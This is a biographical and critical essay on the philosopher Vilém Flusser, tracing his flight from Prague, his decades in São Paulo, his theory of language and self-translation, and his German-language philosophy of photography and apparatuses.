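# Vilém Flusser: his life and work from Prague through São Paulo to European media philosophy

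## Prague, exile and self-education, 1920–1959

Vilém Flusser (1920–1991) was a Prague-born philosopher and essayist who wrote about language, migration, images and the devices that produce them. He grew up in a Jewish family, fled the German occupation at eighteen and spent about three decades in São Paulo, becoming a Brazilian citizen in 1950. He returned to Europe in 1972. Most readers outside Brazil know him for his short German books of the 1980s on photography, computers and the future of writing. They read him for his account of how thinking changes once images and numerical codes take over functions of the alphabet. The website Flusser Club, in *Vilém Flusser*, calls this shift "the radical change of human communication structures".

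For some twenty years Flusser worked in business in Brazil and did his philosophy in the evenings. His central idea in those years was what he called groundlessness (*Bodenlosigkeit*), living and thinking without a homeland, tradition or belief to rely on.

### Prague before the occupation

Educated Jewish families in interwar Prague spoke both Czech and German. In *Bodenlos*, the "philosophical autobiography" published in 1992, the year after his death, Flusser calls both languages his mother tongues and says he slid from one to the other without noticing. Edith Barth, whom he met in 1937 and later married, grew up speaking Czech and at about twelve refused to speak German at all, so her parents sent her to a German lyceum, as she told Finger (2007) in *Prager Erinnerungen*. Flusser never wrote in Czech. His biographers, Bernardo and Guldin, say in *Quando* that he found it too sweet.

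Flusser's father, Gustav, was born in 1885 in the small town of Rakovník, studied at Prague's German University and taught mathematics and Czech at the German business school, according to *Gustav Flusser. Biographische Spuren eines deutschen Juden in Prag*, a study of his life. He also translated political pamphlets and wrote for the journal *Die Wahrheit*, hoping to get people of different faiths and politics to talk to one another. Flusser gave a grander account in a 1976 letter, quoted by Ströhl (2000) in *Hommage an Vilém Flusser*, in which his father studied under Einstein and belonged to the Friday circle around Tomáš Masaryk, the first Czechoslovak president. Gustav had his son reading Kant and the German idealists early. Outside the home, Marx, Freud and Husserl were in fashion, as Ströhl notes in *Exkurs*. Flusser came to Heidegger later, in Brazil.

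Flusser writes that "of course" he was a Marxist, and for the wrong reasons. He was young, and as a native of Prague he thought Marxism might do for the world what the city had already done on a small scale for its Czechs, Germans and Jews. He also longed for religion, but Jewish ritual seemed to him an empty form, and the memory of pogroms ruled out Christianity. Real Marxists called people like him drawing-room communists, and he thought their contempt fair. The Moscow show trials repelled him. As the threat from Germany grew, he half-heartedly adopted a Zionism with Marxist elements, mainly as a way of standing up to the Nazis. Ströhl says that Flusser always rejected Zionism, but this cannot be right, since Edith too remembered a period when the couple were Zionists and thought of emigrating to Palestine.

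### The flight

Flusser Studies, the online journal devoted to him, dates the start of his philosophy studies at Charles University to 1938. Ströhl and an older biographical note, Equivalence's *Vilém Flusser*, give 1939. The earlier year fits better because German troops occupied Prague in March 1939 and he left soon afterwards. Edith recalled that he had been at the university only briefly; a start in 1939 would have left him a few weeks at most.

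Edith's father, Gustav Barth, owned a well-known automat restaurant and had been moving money abroad. He pleaded with Vilém's father, Gustav Flusser, to leave. Edith remembered the argument as almost a physical fight, with her father gripping the other man. Gustav Flusser had an invitation from the university in Jerusalem and could have taken the whole family, but he stayed.

Barth was already in London when the Germans arrived, and the Gestapo, which wanted him back because of his property, would not let his wife and daughter leave. The two women queued for days. In Finger's interview, Edith describes an official who screamed at them and threw down their passports, and a young man beside him who stamped them behind his back. Vilém already had his exit permit and took the train with them the next day. He had no British visa, so the Dutch stopped him at the border and gave him three days to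 get one or be sent back to a German camp. Barth bribed a ministry official in London, who travelled to the border and fetched Vilém, while the others the Dutch had turned back remained there.

All this happened in the spring of 1939. Guldin and Bernardo (2017), in *Vilém Flusser (1920-1991)*, say that Flusser was not yet nineteen when he left, which puts his departure before 12 May. Ströhl and Equivalence both date it to 1940. Flusser may have started the confusion himself, because in a late self-portrait he gave 1940 as the year of his stay in England.

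Flusser spent a term at the London School of Economics. When the bombing came, Barth hired a small bus and told the driver to go as far as the petrol would last, and they reached Cornwall. Flusser hoped to study at Exeter but could not. He cut the other refugees' hair and played chess. Panama and Shanghai were possible destinations, but the family chose Brazil, whose officials wanted them baptised first, and sailed from Southampton on the *Highland Patriot*. Edith's chronology is doubtful here, because she remembered months in Cornwall after the bombing of London began, yet the heavy raids started only in September 1940, and both Flusser Studies and the biographers place the couple in Brazil that same year. Ströhl gives 1941, but as the year they settled in São Paulo, so it need not conflict with a landing in 1940.

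When the ship reached Rio de Janeiro, Flusser learned that his father had died in Buchenwald. The Nazis later murdered his mother, sister and grandparents. According to Flusser Studies, they were taken to Auschwitz and then to Theresienstadt, where they died. The order was almost certainly the reverse, since the Germans gathered Bohemian Jews in the Theresienstadt ghetto, north of Prague, before deporting many of them to Auschwitz. Ströhl writes that the only members of the family to survive were Vilém and his cousin David, who later worked in Jerusalem as a historian of early Christianity.

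### Radios by day

Flusser was "self-taught" in a fairly exact sense. He began a degree twice, in Prague and in London, and the war ended both attempts. Equivalence states that he completed his education in Brazil, which is misleading if it suggests a university, because Flusser Studies lists his later posts and memberships but no degree. In August 1951 he wrote to Columbia University that since his arrival in Brazil "my contact with recent philosophy has been restricted to reading". The Swiss scholar Guldin uses this letter and many others to reconstruct the decade in *Ich habe gegen Pathos zu kämpfen gehabt*.

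Flusser had a wife and soon three children to support. He worked first for a Czech import-export firm and then in manufacturing. According to Ströhl, he was a director in his father-in-law's radio factory; according to Flusser Studies, he managed a factory for electronic transformers until 1961. These were presumably the same business. By 1958 he could hardly stand the work. He told a Swiss publisher, "I have a radio factory", and said he would not be able to go on making radios much longer.

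Flusser's reading can be pieced together from his letters. He came from Europe with an interest in Bertrand Russell, the Vienna Circle and Wittgenstein, who he thought cured anyone of metaphysics. Even so, by August 1952 he was confessing to his cousin David that Heidegger and Jaspers had lured him into their "Nordic" primeval forest. Later in the decade he read the philosophy of science alongside the mystics Meister Eckhart and Angelus Silesius, as well as Buddhist thought and Vedanta, the Hindu philosophy that treats the self and ultimate reality as one. Ströhl adds that he read Husserl and studied Portuguese intensively. This unusual mix of self-directed reading left Flusser well placed to see that logicians in England and existentialists in Germany had stopped reading each other, which became the subject of his first attempt at a book.

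### "Das Zwanzigste Jahrhundert"

In the autumn of 1950 Flusser started a history of eighteenth-century thought. The introduction tried to connect the Anglo-American concept of logic with the German concept of history. He offered the project to Columbia, but neither the manuscript nor any reply has survived.

He dropped it for a larger project, *Das Zwanzigste Jahrhundert. Versuch einer subjektiven Synthese* ("The Twentieth Century: An Attempt at a Subjective Synthesis"), which was the first book he finished and remained unpublished. Guldin infers from the correspondence with publishers that Flusser completed it in the autumn of 1957, while van Loyen, in *Der mühsame Auftakt einer publizistischen Karriere*, favours early summer. The 221-page typescript has six chapters, which move in a spiral through politics, society, science, art, philosophy and religion. According to Guldin, Flusser aimed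 to join the West to the East and modern science to the Vedanta. He chose the motto "Ex Ponto", after the letters that the Roman poet Ovid wrote from exile on the Black Sea.

The editors who rejected Flusser's book in 1958 saw clearly what kind of writer he was. Beck in Munich told him that the text hardly got beyond the beginnings of essays and that he should develop single chapters separately. Flusser agreed, saying he had written it only to clear up problems that tormented him. The small Origo press in Zurich passed it to a reader, Hellmut Wolff, who found it brilliant, uneven and too journalistic. Flusser answered that he was incapable of writing systematically, since he considered "system" another word for a lie. Origo's publisher, Hans Wyss, compared the book's method to hacking through lianas and cacti with a pocket knife. He preferred Flusser's next manuscript, a history of the devil,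 but wanted 5,000 dollars from him to print it.

Flusser responded to each refusal by sending more work, in the form of short "devil legends" left over from the devil book. Guldin regards these legends as the origin of his later philosophical fictions. Beck's advice also had a lasting effect, and several of Flusser's later books began as lectures and essays that he reworked into chapters. He told Wyss that his strong desire to publish was mostly an attempt to break his isolation and get into conversation with people. In March 1959 Beck rejected the devil book as well.

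### Groundlessness

*Bodenlos* opens with the word "absurd", which Flusser says originally meant groundless in the sense of rootless, like a cut flower in a vase on the breakfast table. (The etymology is doubtful, since the Latin *absurdus* meant out of tune, but his point does not depend on it.) Anyone who imagines being the flower can feel its urge to push roots into some soil or other. He adds two further senses. The planets are groundless because they circle the sun to no purpose. The sentence "two times two is four at seven in the evening in São Paulo" is groundless because, he says, true and false do not apply to it. A logician might well answer that the sentence is true, with a superfluous time and place attached, but Flusser uses it to evoke a feeling of dizziness.

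Flusser calls this mood religious. Religions arise from it because they offer people something to hold on to, but the mood also erodes that hold. He thinks everyone knows the mood and most people manage to push it aside. But some are in it "objectively", either because events threw them out of the reality that sheltered them or because they saw through that reality and left. He says he writes about himself because such people can serve others as laboratories.

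In *Die Freiheit des Fremden*, Kurbacher points to a passage about the 1940s in which Flusser distinguishes two losses he suffered as a refugee. He lost his models, the ways of experiencing, knowing and valuing that he had from Prague. He also lost the structure that held those models in order, the Western tradition itself, which now looked to him like the rules of a meaningless game. Someone who has lost only the models can adopt new ones, but someone who has also lost the structure has no basis for choosing among them. Ströhl reports that Flusser toyed repeatedly with the idea of suicide in these years. According to Bernardo and Guldin's *O homem sem chão*, he decided against it partly on philosophical grounds, because suicide struck him as one more piece of metaphysics and a dishonest way out of the absurd.

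In an essay on homelessness reprinted in *Bodenlos*, Flusser argues that losing a homeland can free people by making them aware of their habits. His example is the Czech dish svíčková (roast sirloin), which stirred feelings in him that he could hardly analyse and for which the German *Heimweh* (homesickness) was the right word. Losing the homeland dispels this cosy feeling, he says, and reveals it as the seat of most prejudices, in the literal sense of judgements people make before any conscious judgement. At home people don't notice their habits, which block out much information. The immigrant has to learn the natives' habits deliberately, as rules, and so sees how banal they are, which is why the natives find him ugly. Flusser still thinks people need some habits. He distinguishes the homeland (*Heimat*), which a person can do without, from the dwelling (*Wohnung*), which everyone needs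 because without some familiar surroundings nothing new would stand out.

By his own account, Flusser felt the universe collapse when he left Prague, and he took the cutting of his ties for surgery. In wartime London he began to think that these were the pains of a birth, and his question changed from "free from what?" to "free for what?" In a 1985 lecture on the stateless and patriots, which Bernardo and Guldin discuss, he drew the moral conclusion that nobody is responsible for ties of blood and soil, since nobody chose them, but that a migrant who has cut those ties can form new ones, to friends or to the woman he loves, and take responsibility for them.

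The argument is attractive but has some obvious weak points. The lecture presents Turks in Germany, Palestinians in the Emirates and Polish scientists at Harvard as one vanguard of humanity, but the freedom to form new ties depends heavily on papers and money, and Flusser's father-in-law could supply both. Bernardo and Guldin insist that the liberation does nothing to soften the tragedy. Kurbacher similarly argues against reading Flusser as an ordinary existentialist, because his freedom began in flight, which he experienced as a betrayal of those who stayed, and he could affirm that freedom only later. Flusser also came to think he had too many homelands rather than none. He wrote that he was at home in at least four languages and felt compelled to translate everything he wrote into the others and back again, a practice scholars call self-translation.

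### *Bodenlos* and the biography as sources

*Bodenlos* is the best record of how Flusser later saw his youth, but it is a thin source for what happened. In the Prague chapter he gives hardly any dates and avoids "I" throughout, writing *man* ("one") instead: one was a Marxist, one could not imagine leaving. He says in the introduction that he means to bear witness to a mood, and he chose his material accordingly.

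The study of his father finds that Flusser's memories of Prague follow the familiar story of a "city of three peoples" and also reflect his father's own efforts at mediation. Ströhl considers the idea of three cultures misleading, because it mixes religion with language and because the groups were already hard to tell apart at the time. He nevertheless admires how vividly Flusser conveys the tensions between them. Flusser's other recollections also call for caution. He once wrote that his ancestors seemed to have lived in Prague for more than a thousand years, but his father came from Rakovník, so this can at most be true of his mother's side.

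Guldin and Bernardo's 2017 biography, the first of Flusser, checks accounts of his life against letters and other people's memories. More importantly, it corrects the emphasis that earlier accounts placed on a single period. Ströhl had presented Flusser as an old European permanently marked by Prague, while the engineer Milton Vargas, a close friend in São Paulo, held that the Brazilian years had formed him entirely. Borrowing an image from Wittgenstein, Guldin and Bernardo describe his life as overlapping fibres, with no single centre and no thread running its whole length. They also offer a simple reason why Flusser, unlike many refugees in Brazil, did not spend the war waiting to go home. He was eighteen when he left and had not yet established an identity he could return to.

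## Philosopher and lecturer in São Paulo, 1960–1972

In March 1959 Flusser wrote to his cousin David that he had spent years in what he called solitary confinement, and that nobody whose judgement mattered to him had wanted to read his work. Within three years he was lecturing to philosophers and writing for a major newspaper. *Flusser-Quellen* (Sander, 2002), an annotated bibliography with a chronicle of Flusser's life, dates the change to 1960, when he made contact with the Brazilian Institute of Philosophy (IBF).

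### The institute and the newspaper

The jurist Miguel Reale, the engineer Milton Vargas and the philosopher Vicente Ferreira da Silva had founded the IBF with others in 1949. It was conservative and stood apart from the University of São Paulo, whose philosophers leaned towards Marxism. Bornhausen recalls in *Communicology and Education* that the university denied posts to both Ferreira da Silva and the modernist writer Oswald de Andrade in 1954. With that history, the institute's members had little reason to ask Flusser for a degree. He lectured there on the philosophy of language and published in its journal, and Reale made him a member in 1962.

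Ferreira da Silva was Flusser's main opponent there. He had started as a mathematical logician and moved to Heidegger and the philosophy of myth, much as Flusser had gone from the Vienna Circle to Heidegger. "We fought each other daily and grew through each other," Flusser wrote of him. Ferreira da Silva died in a car crash in 1963. That year Flusser gave seventeen lectures on language at the IBF, and the arguments with his audience led him to write a manuscript on doubt and the absurd.

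Flusser owed his start in journalism to teenage school friends of his daughter Dinah, who came to the house every Wednesday for a philosophy class. They lobbied for his essay "Praga, a cidade de Kafka" ("Prague, the City of Kafka") to be published. The literary supplement of *O Estado de São Paulo* printed it in October 1961, and the supplement's editor, Décio de Almeida Prado, asked for more. Flusser Club counts more than 250 pieces by Flusser in Brazilian newspapers and magazines.

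In an essay on the essay form, which *Vilém Flusser: éloge du dialogue* (Batličková, 2022) quotes at length, Flusser argues that academic prose is intellectually honest but existentially dishonest, because the writer commits his intellect and leaves out his body. He thought a treatise informs its readers, whereas an essay tries to change them, so he did not regard his essays as popularising. He used no footnotes and hardly any quotations for the same reason. According to Batličková, his fellow philosophers did not take him very seriously.

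### Teaching posts

Sources give different dates for his teaching posts. Hanke's *The Communication and Media Theory of Vilém Flusser, Pioneer of Media Studies* places him at the University of São Paulo as early as 1959. Sources also give four different starting years for his post at FAAP (Fundação Armando Alvares Penteado), a private college in the city.

| Institution | Subject | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
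| Engineering school, University of São Paulo | Philosophy of science | 1959 (Hanke, Flusser Club); 1967 (Sander) |
| FAAP | Communication theory | 1962 (Flusser Studies); 1963 (Hanke); 1964–1970 (Sander); 1967–1972 (Bornhausen) |
| Technological Institute of Aeronautics, São José dos Campos | Philosophy of language | 1965 (Sander, Hanke) |
| Drama and film schools, São Paulo | Philosophy of communication | 1967 (Sander) |

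Flusser's teaching at the engineering school much more likely began in 1967. He started there as a stand-in for his friend Vargas, who held the chair. In March 1959 he described himself as a prisoner, which he would hardly have done if he had been lecturing at the university that year.

Flusser's communication course at FAAP almost certainly dates from 1967, rather than 1962 or 1964, though he may have held an earlier appointment there. Heilmair and Santilli (2020), in *O engajamento*, found that his correspondence with the college begins in 1967. Hanke adds that Flusser recalled discussing the plan in Boston with Noam Chomsky, the philosopher W. V. Quine and the historian of science Giorgio de Santillana. Flusser was in Boston on his American lecture tour in the winter of 1966–67. Sander's closing date of 1970 is too early, since Flusser later asked the college for the handouts from his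 1971 lectures.

Over the course's three semesters, students asked first what human communication is, then how it can be studied, and finally how it should be and what they could do about it. Flusser wanted teaching to resemble a game with few data and many rules, whereas ordinary schooling gave students as much data as possible and left little room for invention. His former students remember packed rooms. If Sander is right, Flusser was also still running the factory at the time and gave it up only when he left for Europe, not in 1961.

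### *Língua e realidade*

Flusser's first published book, *Língua e realidade* ("Language and Reality"), appeared in 1963. It argues that language shapes the reality it describes. In Flusser's account, what reaches the senses becomes a fact for us only when we put it into words, and words come in sentences, with subjects, predicates and tenses. We then find that same order in things and suppose it was there all along. Since languages order their sentences differently, each forms a reality of its own. Flusser was opposing a view most people take for granted, that the world consists of facts, languages label them, and a translator swaps one set of labels for another. The early Wittgenstein held a refined version of this view, in which language maps reality.

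In a later summary, which Sander prints, Flusser called the relation between language and reality a feedback. He wrote that it concerned being and knowledge, but above all aesthetics. A poet who coins an expression adds to the world of everyone who adopts it. The novelist João Guimarães Rosa, whose own Portuguese was full of invented words, sent him an ecstatic telegram.

Suppose Flusser writes *Der Mensch ist bodenlos*, "man is groundless", and the sentence has to be translated into Portuguese. Portuguese has two verbs for "is", so the translator must decide whether groundlessness is part of what human beings are (*é*) or a state they happen to be in and might get out of (*está*). The German leaves this open, and Flusser may never have noticed the question. *Boden* is also the soil of the Nazi slogan *Blut und Boden* ("blood and soil"), so a refugee who calls himself *bodenlos* is also rejecting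 what the slogan offered. The Portuguese *sem chão*, "without a floor", lacks this association.

### Self-translation as a method

An ordinary translator who runs into this difficulty has to guess what the author meant, but an author translating himself can change the original. After choosing *é* or *está*, he returns to the German and finds it vague, so he adds a phrase, which may then upset the next step of the argument. Flusser worked this way for the rest of his life, in German, Portuguese, English and French. His method followed from his view that two different sentences are two different thoughts. A translation was therefore a second attempt at the problem, and a claim that failed in the new language may have been persuasive because of the grammar of the old one.

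Flusser also had practical reasons for working this way. From 1960 he needed Portuguese texts for lectures and journals, while he still hoped for a German publisher. The resulting versions could differ drastically. Mendes (2008), in *Bienal de São Paulo 1973*, compares *Coisas que me cercam* ("Things That Surround Me"), a collection of seventeen essays that Flusser offered to Brazilian publishers in 1970, with the French book that grew out of it three years later. Only three or four of the French book's ten essays come from the earlier collection.

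The main objection to *Língua e realidade* is that the differences it relies on can be explained in any of the languages concerned. A German speaker knows that some conditions are permanent and others temporary, and can say so with an extra word or two. The linguist Roman Jakobson had made the general point in 1959 that languages differ in what they oblige speakers to express, though almost anything can be expressed in any of them. On this view, Portuguese and German speakers share one reality but habitually mention different aspects of it.

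Flusser could reply that adding words to the German sentence makes it a different sentence, and so a different thought. He could also appeal to his definition of reality, which Hanke quotes, as whatever we run into on the way to death and so what concerns us. If a language makes its speakers constantly attend to a distinction, that distinction is part of what concerns them. This is a fair answer, but it concedes a good deal, because reality now means something close to "what matters to us", and few people would deny that language affects that. His use of the word "feedback" is also a problem, because feedback requires something other than language, and then language does not make reality alone. The modest version of the thesis survives, and self-translation requires only that version.

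### *A história do diabo*

Flusser's second book (1965) was the Portuguese version of the history of the devil that German-language publishers had refused in the 1950s. Flusser treats the devil as whatever keeps the world going in time, which makes "devil", "progress" and "history" synonyms. He remarks that he might as well have called the book "Evolution". He takes the seven deadly sins in turn as stages of that progress. Lust is the drive of life. He places language under pride, with poetry, music, painting and science as its branches. Sloth, or sadness of the heart, brings the intellect to a standstill, after which lust returns. The book at first seems lighter and more playful than the rest of his work in the 1960s, which centred on the philosophy of language.

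### The foreign ministry's envoy

In 1966, two years after the armed forces seized power in Brazil, the foreign ministry sent Flusser abroad as its delegate for cultural cooperation. He had not been in Europe since 1940. *Chronologie*, a calendar of his dealings with France, records his stops in Italy, Madrid, Vienna, Germany and Strasbourg, on which he told his students he had no comment "for Wittgensteinian reasons". He lectured in Bonn in October on contemporary Brazilian culture, at Yale in December on experiments with language in Brazil, and in New York in January on Brazilian existentialism. He also approached newspapers during the trip, and articles followed in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

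Flusser, a refugee from one dictatorship, was now promoting the culture of another, and his ties to the IBF make this harder to dismiss. *They are all Auschwitz*, Mota e Silva's study of Flusser under military rule, shows that the institute became a mouthpiece for the regime and that Reale later helped write the 1969 constitutional amendment that consolidated it. In 1965 Alfredo Augusto Becker, another jurist from the circle, used Flusser's idea that people exist only in conversation to defend the coup. Becker argued that the state is also a web of relations, so it may bend the law to preserve itself. In his reply that August, Flusser only apologised for answering late. Mota e Silva insists that Flusser did not share the institute's politics. His later letters support this, but the most outspoken date from after he had left Brazil.

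### The São Paulo Biennial

Flusser had been writing about the Biennial, the city's large international art exhibition, since 1965. In his 1967 article, he invited visitors to suspend their values and look at Pop Art as applied phenomenology. The poet Lupe Cotrim Garaude, from the university's circle, replied in the same newspaper that suspending one's values was alienating, and she also attacked him as an educator.

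By 1971 the São Paulo Biennial was in difficulty. Artists abroad had boycotted it in 1969, and its founder, the industrialist Francisco Matarazzo Sobrinho, wanted a new formula. Flusser took part in a round table of critics that September, and in March 1972 Matarazzo invited him to help redesign the event. Flusser blamed the crisis of art on poor communication with the wider public. He proposed replacing the display of finished works with teams of artists, scientists and townspeople, who would work on themes such as the window, the apartment and the primary school under rules borrowed from game theory. One group would make cutlery and bus shelters out of São Paulo's rubbish. He told a Lausanne newspaper that it was a dramatic moment in his life, the chance to put a theory into practice.

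Lack of money spoiled the plan. Flusser asked for 10,000 dollars in expenses and received 2,000, and in January 1973 Matarazzo told him that the foundation regarded his travels as a private matter. Mendes finds only two of Flusser's original proposals in the exhibition that opened that autumn: a Canadian team's project on the sounds of the city, and a project by the French artist Fred Forest, who placed blank spaces in newspapers for readers to fill. The authorities held Forest for questioning after a street performance. No record shows that Flusser attended the exhibition.

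### Why he left

Flusser Studies dates the couple's departure to 1971, but the invitation from Matarazzo rules that out. Sander writes that they flew to Geneva in May 1972, while the *Chronologie* dates their arrival in Rotterdam to 13 June. They had rented out their house in São Paulo and were prepared for a long stay.

The best evidence for political pressure comes from Flusser himself. In February 1970, a little over a year after the regime had suspended constitutional guarantees, he wrote to Reale that where philosophy is unwelcome, a philosopher can conform, resist, withdraw, carry on regardless or flee. He called flight cowardly and contemptible. By October 1971 he was telling Reale that his work might do Brazil more harm than good, because he awakened doubt when the country wanted enthusiasm. The film-maker Herbert Duschenes, who attended his classes, recalled in 1999 that Flusser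 was terrified of arrest and said he would tell a torturer anything. This is late testimony from a friend, but Duschenes had also lost relatives in the camps and found the fear easy to believe. Hanke reads Flusser's departure as self-exile in reaction to the nationalism that followed the coup.

Still, the regime never moved against him directly, and in 1972 the *Folha de São Paulo* was running a daily column of his. He also had trouble with radical students on the left, who considered him a reactionary because he advised against revolution and associated with the IBF.

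Reference works often give another explanation, that the military government's university reform of 1970 dismissed the philosophy lecturers and Flusser with them. The reform did take place, and Adusp (2011), the university's teachers' association, traces the reform's statute of January 1970 to two of the dictatorship's justice ministers. But Sander's chronicle has no entry for the dismissal, and in Duschenes's account Flusser says he cannot stay at the university because he could not withstand torture, which sounds more like a resignation. Even if he did lose that post, he kept his post at FAAP. Early in 1973 he asked the college for one or two semesters off, and the director granted the leave and congratulated him on his success in Europe.

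The Biennial explains the timing of Flusser's move to Europe and paid a little of the cost, but it cannot be the whole motive, because he could have returned to Brazil afterwards. In February 1973 he wrote to David that he had exhausted Brazil for his work. He said that he perhaps published too much there, ran into censorship everywhere and found academic life boring. He also wrote that he felt repeatedly drawn to a political commitment that was too dangerous at his age and might harm his children, and that Europe offered more room. That August he complained to his former assistant Alan Meyer of thirty years of systematic belittlement in Brazil.

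Fear and frustrated ambition both help explain the move, and the reform probably mattered least. The move became permanent only gradually. In 1974 Flusser wrote to Meyer that his bad conscience at having "provisionally" escaped was perhaps his strongest remaining tie to São Paulo, and he asked why he had got away and his friends had not.

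## Return to Europe and the German-language books, 1972–1991

The Flussers took almost three years to find a place to settle in Europe. According to the *Chronologie*, they moved to Merano, in the Italian Alps, in October 1972 and spent long stretches of the next two years in the Loire valley, at one point in a château. In May 1975 they rented a house in Peypin d'Aigues, a village in Provence. They bought a house in nearby Robion in 1980 and moved there in January 1981. Robion remained Flusser's base until his death, though he spent about half of each year travelling.

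In France, Flusser worked closely with Abraham Moles, Fred Forest and Louis Bec. Moles, who applied information theory to art and household objects, had met him in São Paulo and found him his first French publisher. Forest, the artist behind the blank newspaper spaces, made videos with him about gestures, including those of a photographer at work. Bec, a biologist by training, designed imaginary animals and described them as a zoologist would describe real ones. He and Flusser met nearly every Saturday to discuss what each had done that week. Lenot and Guldin, in their *Introduction* to Flusser's French years, call Bec one of the few friends with whom Flusser never quarrelled.

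### Why France took so little notice

*La force du quotidien* ("The Force of the Everyday"), a French book, grew out of Flusser's unpublished *Coisas que me cercam* and discusses things such as walking sticks, beds, mirrors and cars. He treats each thing as a medium between a person and the world, and therefore also as a message about the society that made it. A discarded bottle, for instance, is a piece of culture returning to nature as rubbish. Flusser wrote the book in English because his French was not good enough, and the publisher, Mame, had it translated. The book is dated 1973, but he did not have a copy until April 1974, and his name was misspelt on it.

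Mame printed almost 3,000 copies and had sold 722 by the end of 1974. The photography scholar Lenot, in *La Force du Quotidien, Mame, 1973*, found only two reviews, though he was searching online during the pandemic and may have missed some. Flusser had been negotiating two more books with Mame, including the autobiography that became *Bodenlos*, when the firm told him in June 1975 that it was closing. A good part of this first failure was therefore bad luck with a publisher, but Flusser also passed up a chance to meet the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Mame invited him to a reception with McLuhan in Paris in June 1973, which Roland Barthes also attended. Flusser was staying two or three hours away but did not go, and told Forest he had grown too fond of his comfort.

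The longer-lasting obstacle was that he belonged to no institution. He taught mainly at art schools in Marseille and Aix, had no degree and lived far from Paris, where the publishers were. In 1982 he gave the Swiss writer Felix Philipp Ingold his own reasons: he lived in relative solitude, nobody in Europe knew him, his style did not please everyone, and his writings fitted no traditional category. He stayed outside academia partly by choice. In a passage of *Bodenlos* quoted in *Between Benjamin and McLuhan*, he says he neither could nor wanted to overcome his aversion to everything academic.

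Lenot, in *Les rendez-vous manqués*, adds an intellectual reason. French theorists of photography followed Barthes in treating a photograph as a trace that a real thing has left on film, whereas Flusser thought this was the illusion to get rid of. This probably explains his reception after his death better than it explains the rejections during his lifetime. His photography book came out in French only in 1996, and most of what he had offered French publishers in the 1970s was about communication. The journal *Cahiers de la Photographie* turned the photography book down in 1983 because it had just published another philosophy of photography, by Henri Van Lier, and could not afford a second.

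In March 1981, two months after moving to Robion, Flusser visited the mayor to propose holding a month-long symposium there in August 1982 on how texts, images and computer codes correspond to one another. Thirty to fifty well-known artists would come with their expenses paid, and about a thousand people would attend, in a village of some 3,200. A trial week took place in August 1981. Flusser expected about twenty-five participants, but Lenot, in *The Failure of the 1981/82 Robion Encounters*, could identify only seven besides Flusser. The main event depended on money from the São Paulo Biennial. When its president wrote in April 1982 that he did not know whether the meeting would be possible, Flusser answered that without a financial commitment he would rather not think about it any more.

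Lenot suggests that this was the turning point at which Flusser gave up on Brazil and France and looked to Germany. The dates only partly support this, because Flusser had already met his future German publisher in February 1981, a month before he went to see the mayor. The failure at Robion did not create that opportunity, but it left him with fewer reasons to pass it up.

### *Für eine Philosophie der Fotografie*

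Andreas Müller-Pohle, a photographer who ran the magazine and press European Photography in Göttingen, met Flusser at a symposium near Düsseldorf and urged him to turn his scattered lectures on photography into a book. Flusser was then more interested in video, which he thought better suited to dialogue. He was also uneasy about German, which he called "my mother and my murderer" in a letter of January 1983. Even so, he agreed in July 1982 and delivered the typescript in December. Müller-Pohle published *Für eine Philosophie der Fotografie* ("Towards a Philosophy of Photography") in May 1983. Flusser's old friend Alex Bloch never forgave him for publishing in German.

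The book was his breakthrough. It received many reviews, was reprinted in 1985 and 1988, and was eventually translated into more than a dozen languages. In *Für eine Philosophy of Caixa Preta*, Lenot reports finding only one sheet of sales figures in the archive. It lists 83 copies for the first nine months of 1985, and he distrusts its arithmetic.

Flusser begins with a history in three stages. In a painted picture the eye wanders back and forth, so if the picture shows a cock crowing and the sun rising, each seems to explain the other. Linear writing took such pictures apart and set their elements in a row, so that the sunrise comes first and causes the crowing. Flusser thinks history and science both depend on this ordering. But texts, especially scientific ones, grew so abstract that people could no longer picture what they described, and photography then turned texts back into pictures.

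Flusser uses the term "technical image" for an image made by an apparatus and therefore dependent on scientific texts. The grey meadow in a black-and-white photograph is a product of optical theory, and the green meadow in a colour photograph depends on the chemistry of dyes as well. The colour photograph therefore involves more theory, although it looks more natural. A photograph looks like a window onto the scene, and people don't notice the theory behind it, so they believe it much as they believe their own eyes.

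A tool such as a hammer changes the thing it hits, whereas an apparatus such as a camera leaves the scene as it was and produces symbols. The camera's program is the set of all the photographs it can take, which is enormous but finite, and each new photograph realises one of them. The person holding the camera is a functionary, whom Flusser defines in his glossary, in the translation that *In Dialog with the Black Box* uses, as someone who "plays with apparatus and acts as a function of apparatus". She knows how to feed the camera and how to get pictures out of it but need not know what happens in between, which is why he also calls it a black box.

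Suppose a photographer wants a picture of a cyclist riding past a row of shops at dusk. Her camera has eleven shutter speeds and her lens seven apertures, which makes 77 combinations. In this light, with this film, seven of them expose the picture correctly. The fastest, 1/500 of a second at f/2, freezes the cyclist but leaves the shops out of focus. A slower one, 1/15 of a second at f/11, keeps the shops sharp but turns the cyclist into a streak. She would prefer both to be sharp. She can set 1/500 at f/11, but the film then gets 1/32 of the light it needs and the picture comes out almost black. So she takes the streak, likes it, and does it again the next evening. Her friends recognise it as her style. Nobody forced her choice, but she chose from a list that other people had drawn up, and she came to want what was on it.

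Flusser thinks the camera's designers are not in control, because they work for a photographic industry with its own program, and that industry serves a wider economy with another. The industry also designs new cameras in response to the pictures people take, so photographers' choices feed back into the program. He sees no final programmer. This bleak view extends the book's argument beyond cameras.

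He wrote the book in three languages, and each version makes this wider subject plainer than the last. In the German edition, the third chapter is titled "Der Fotoapparat", the everyday word for a camera. In the English edition of 1984, it is "The Apparatus". For the Portuguese edition of 1985, he retitled the book *Filosofia da caixa preta* ("Philosophy of the Black Box"), at the suggestion of his friend Maria Lília Leão, and wrote in a new preface that photography was his pretext for discussing apparatuses. He had already told Ingold the same thing in July 1983, two months after the German edition came out.

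### Playing against the camera

At the end of the book Flusser makes an exception for photographers he calls experimental. They know they are dealing with a program and try to get something out of the camera that the program does not contain. He sums this up as "freedom is playing against the camera". He adds that even these photographers do not realise they are working out how anyone can be free among apparatuses. He thinks the answer might also apply to offices, governments and economies.

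His best example was Müller-Pohle himself. For the series *Transformance* (1979–1982), Müller-Pohle took some 10,000 photographs while moving about, without looking through the viewfinder, and selected from them only after developing the film. Lenot's *Flusser and Photographers, Photographers and Flusser* explains that Flusser's preface to the series focuses on this order of events. A camera is made for someone who looks before pressing the button, but Müller-Pohle looked only afterwards. Such examples are rare in Flusser's work. Lenot finds that Flusser wrote nearly all his reviews of photographers as an ordinary viewer of pictures, with Müller-Pohle and the Catalan Joan Fontcuberta as the main exceptions. For his *Herbarium*, Fontcuberta photographed small assemblages of scrap metal and plastic to look like botanical specimens.

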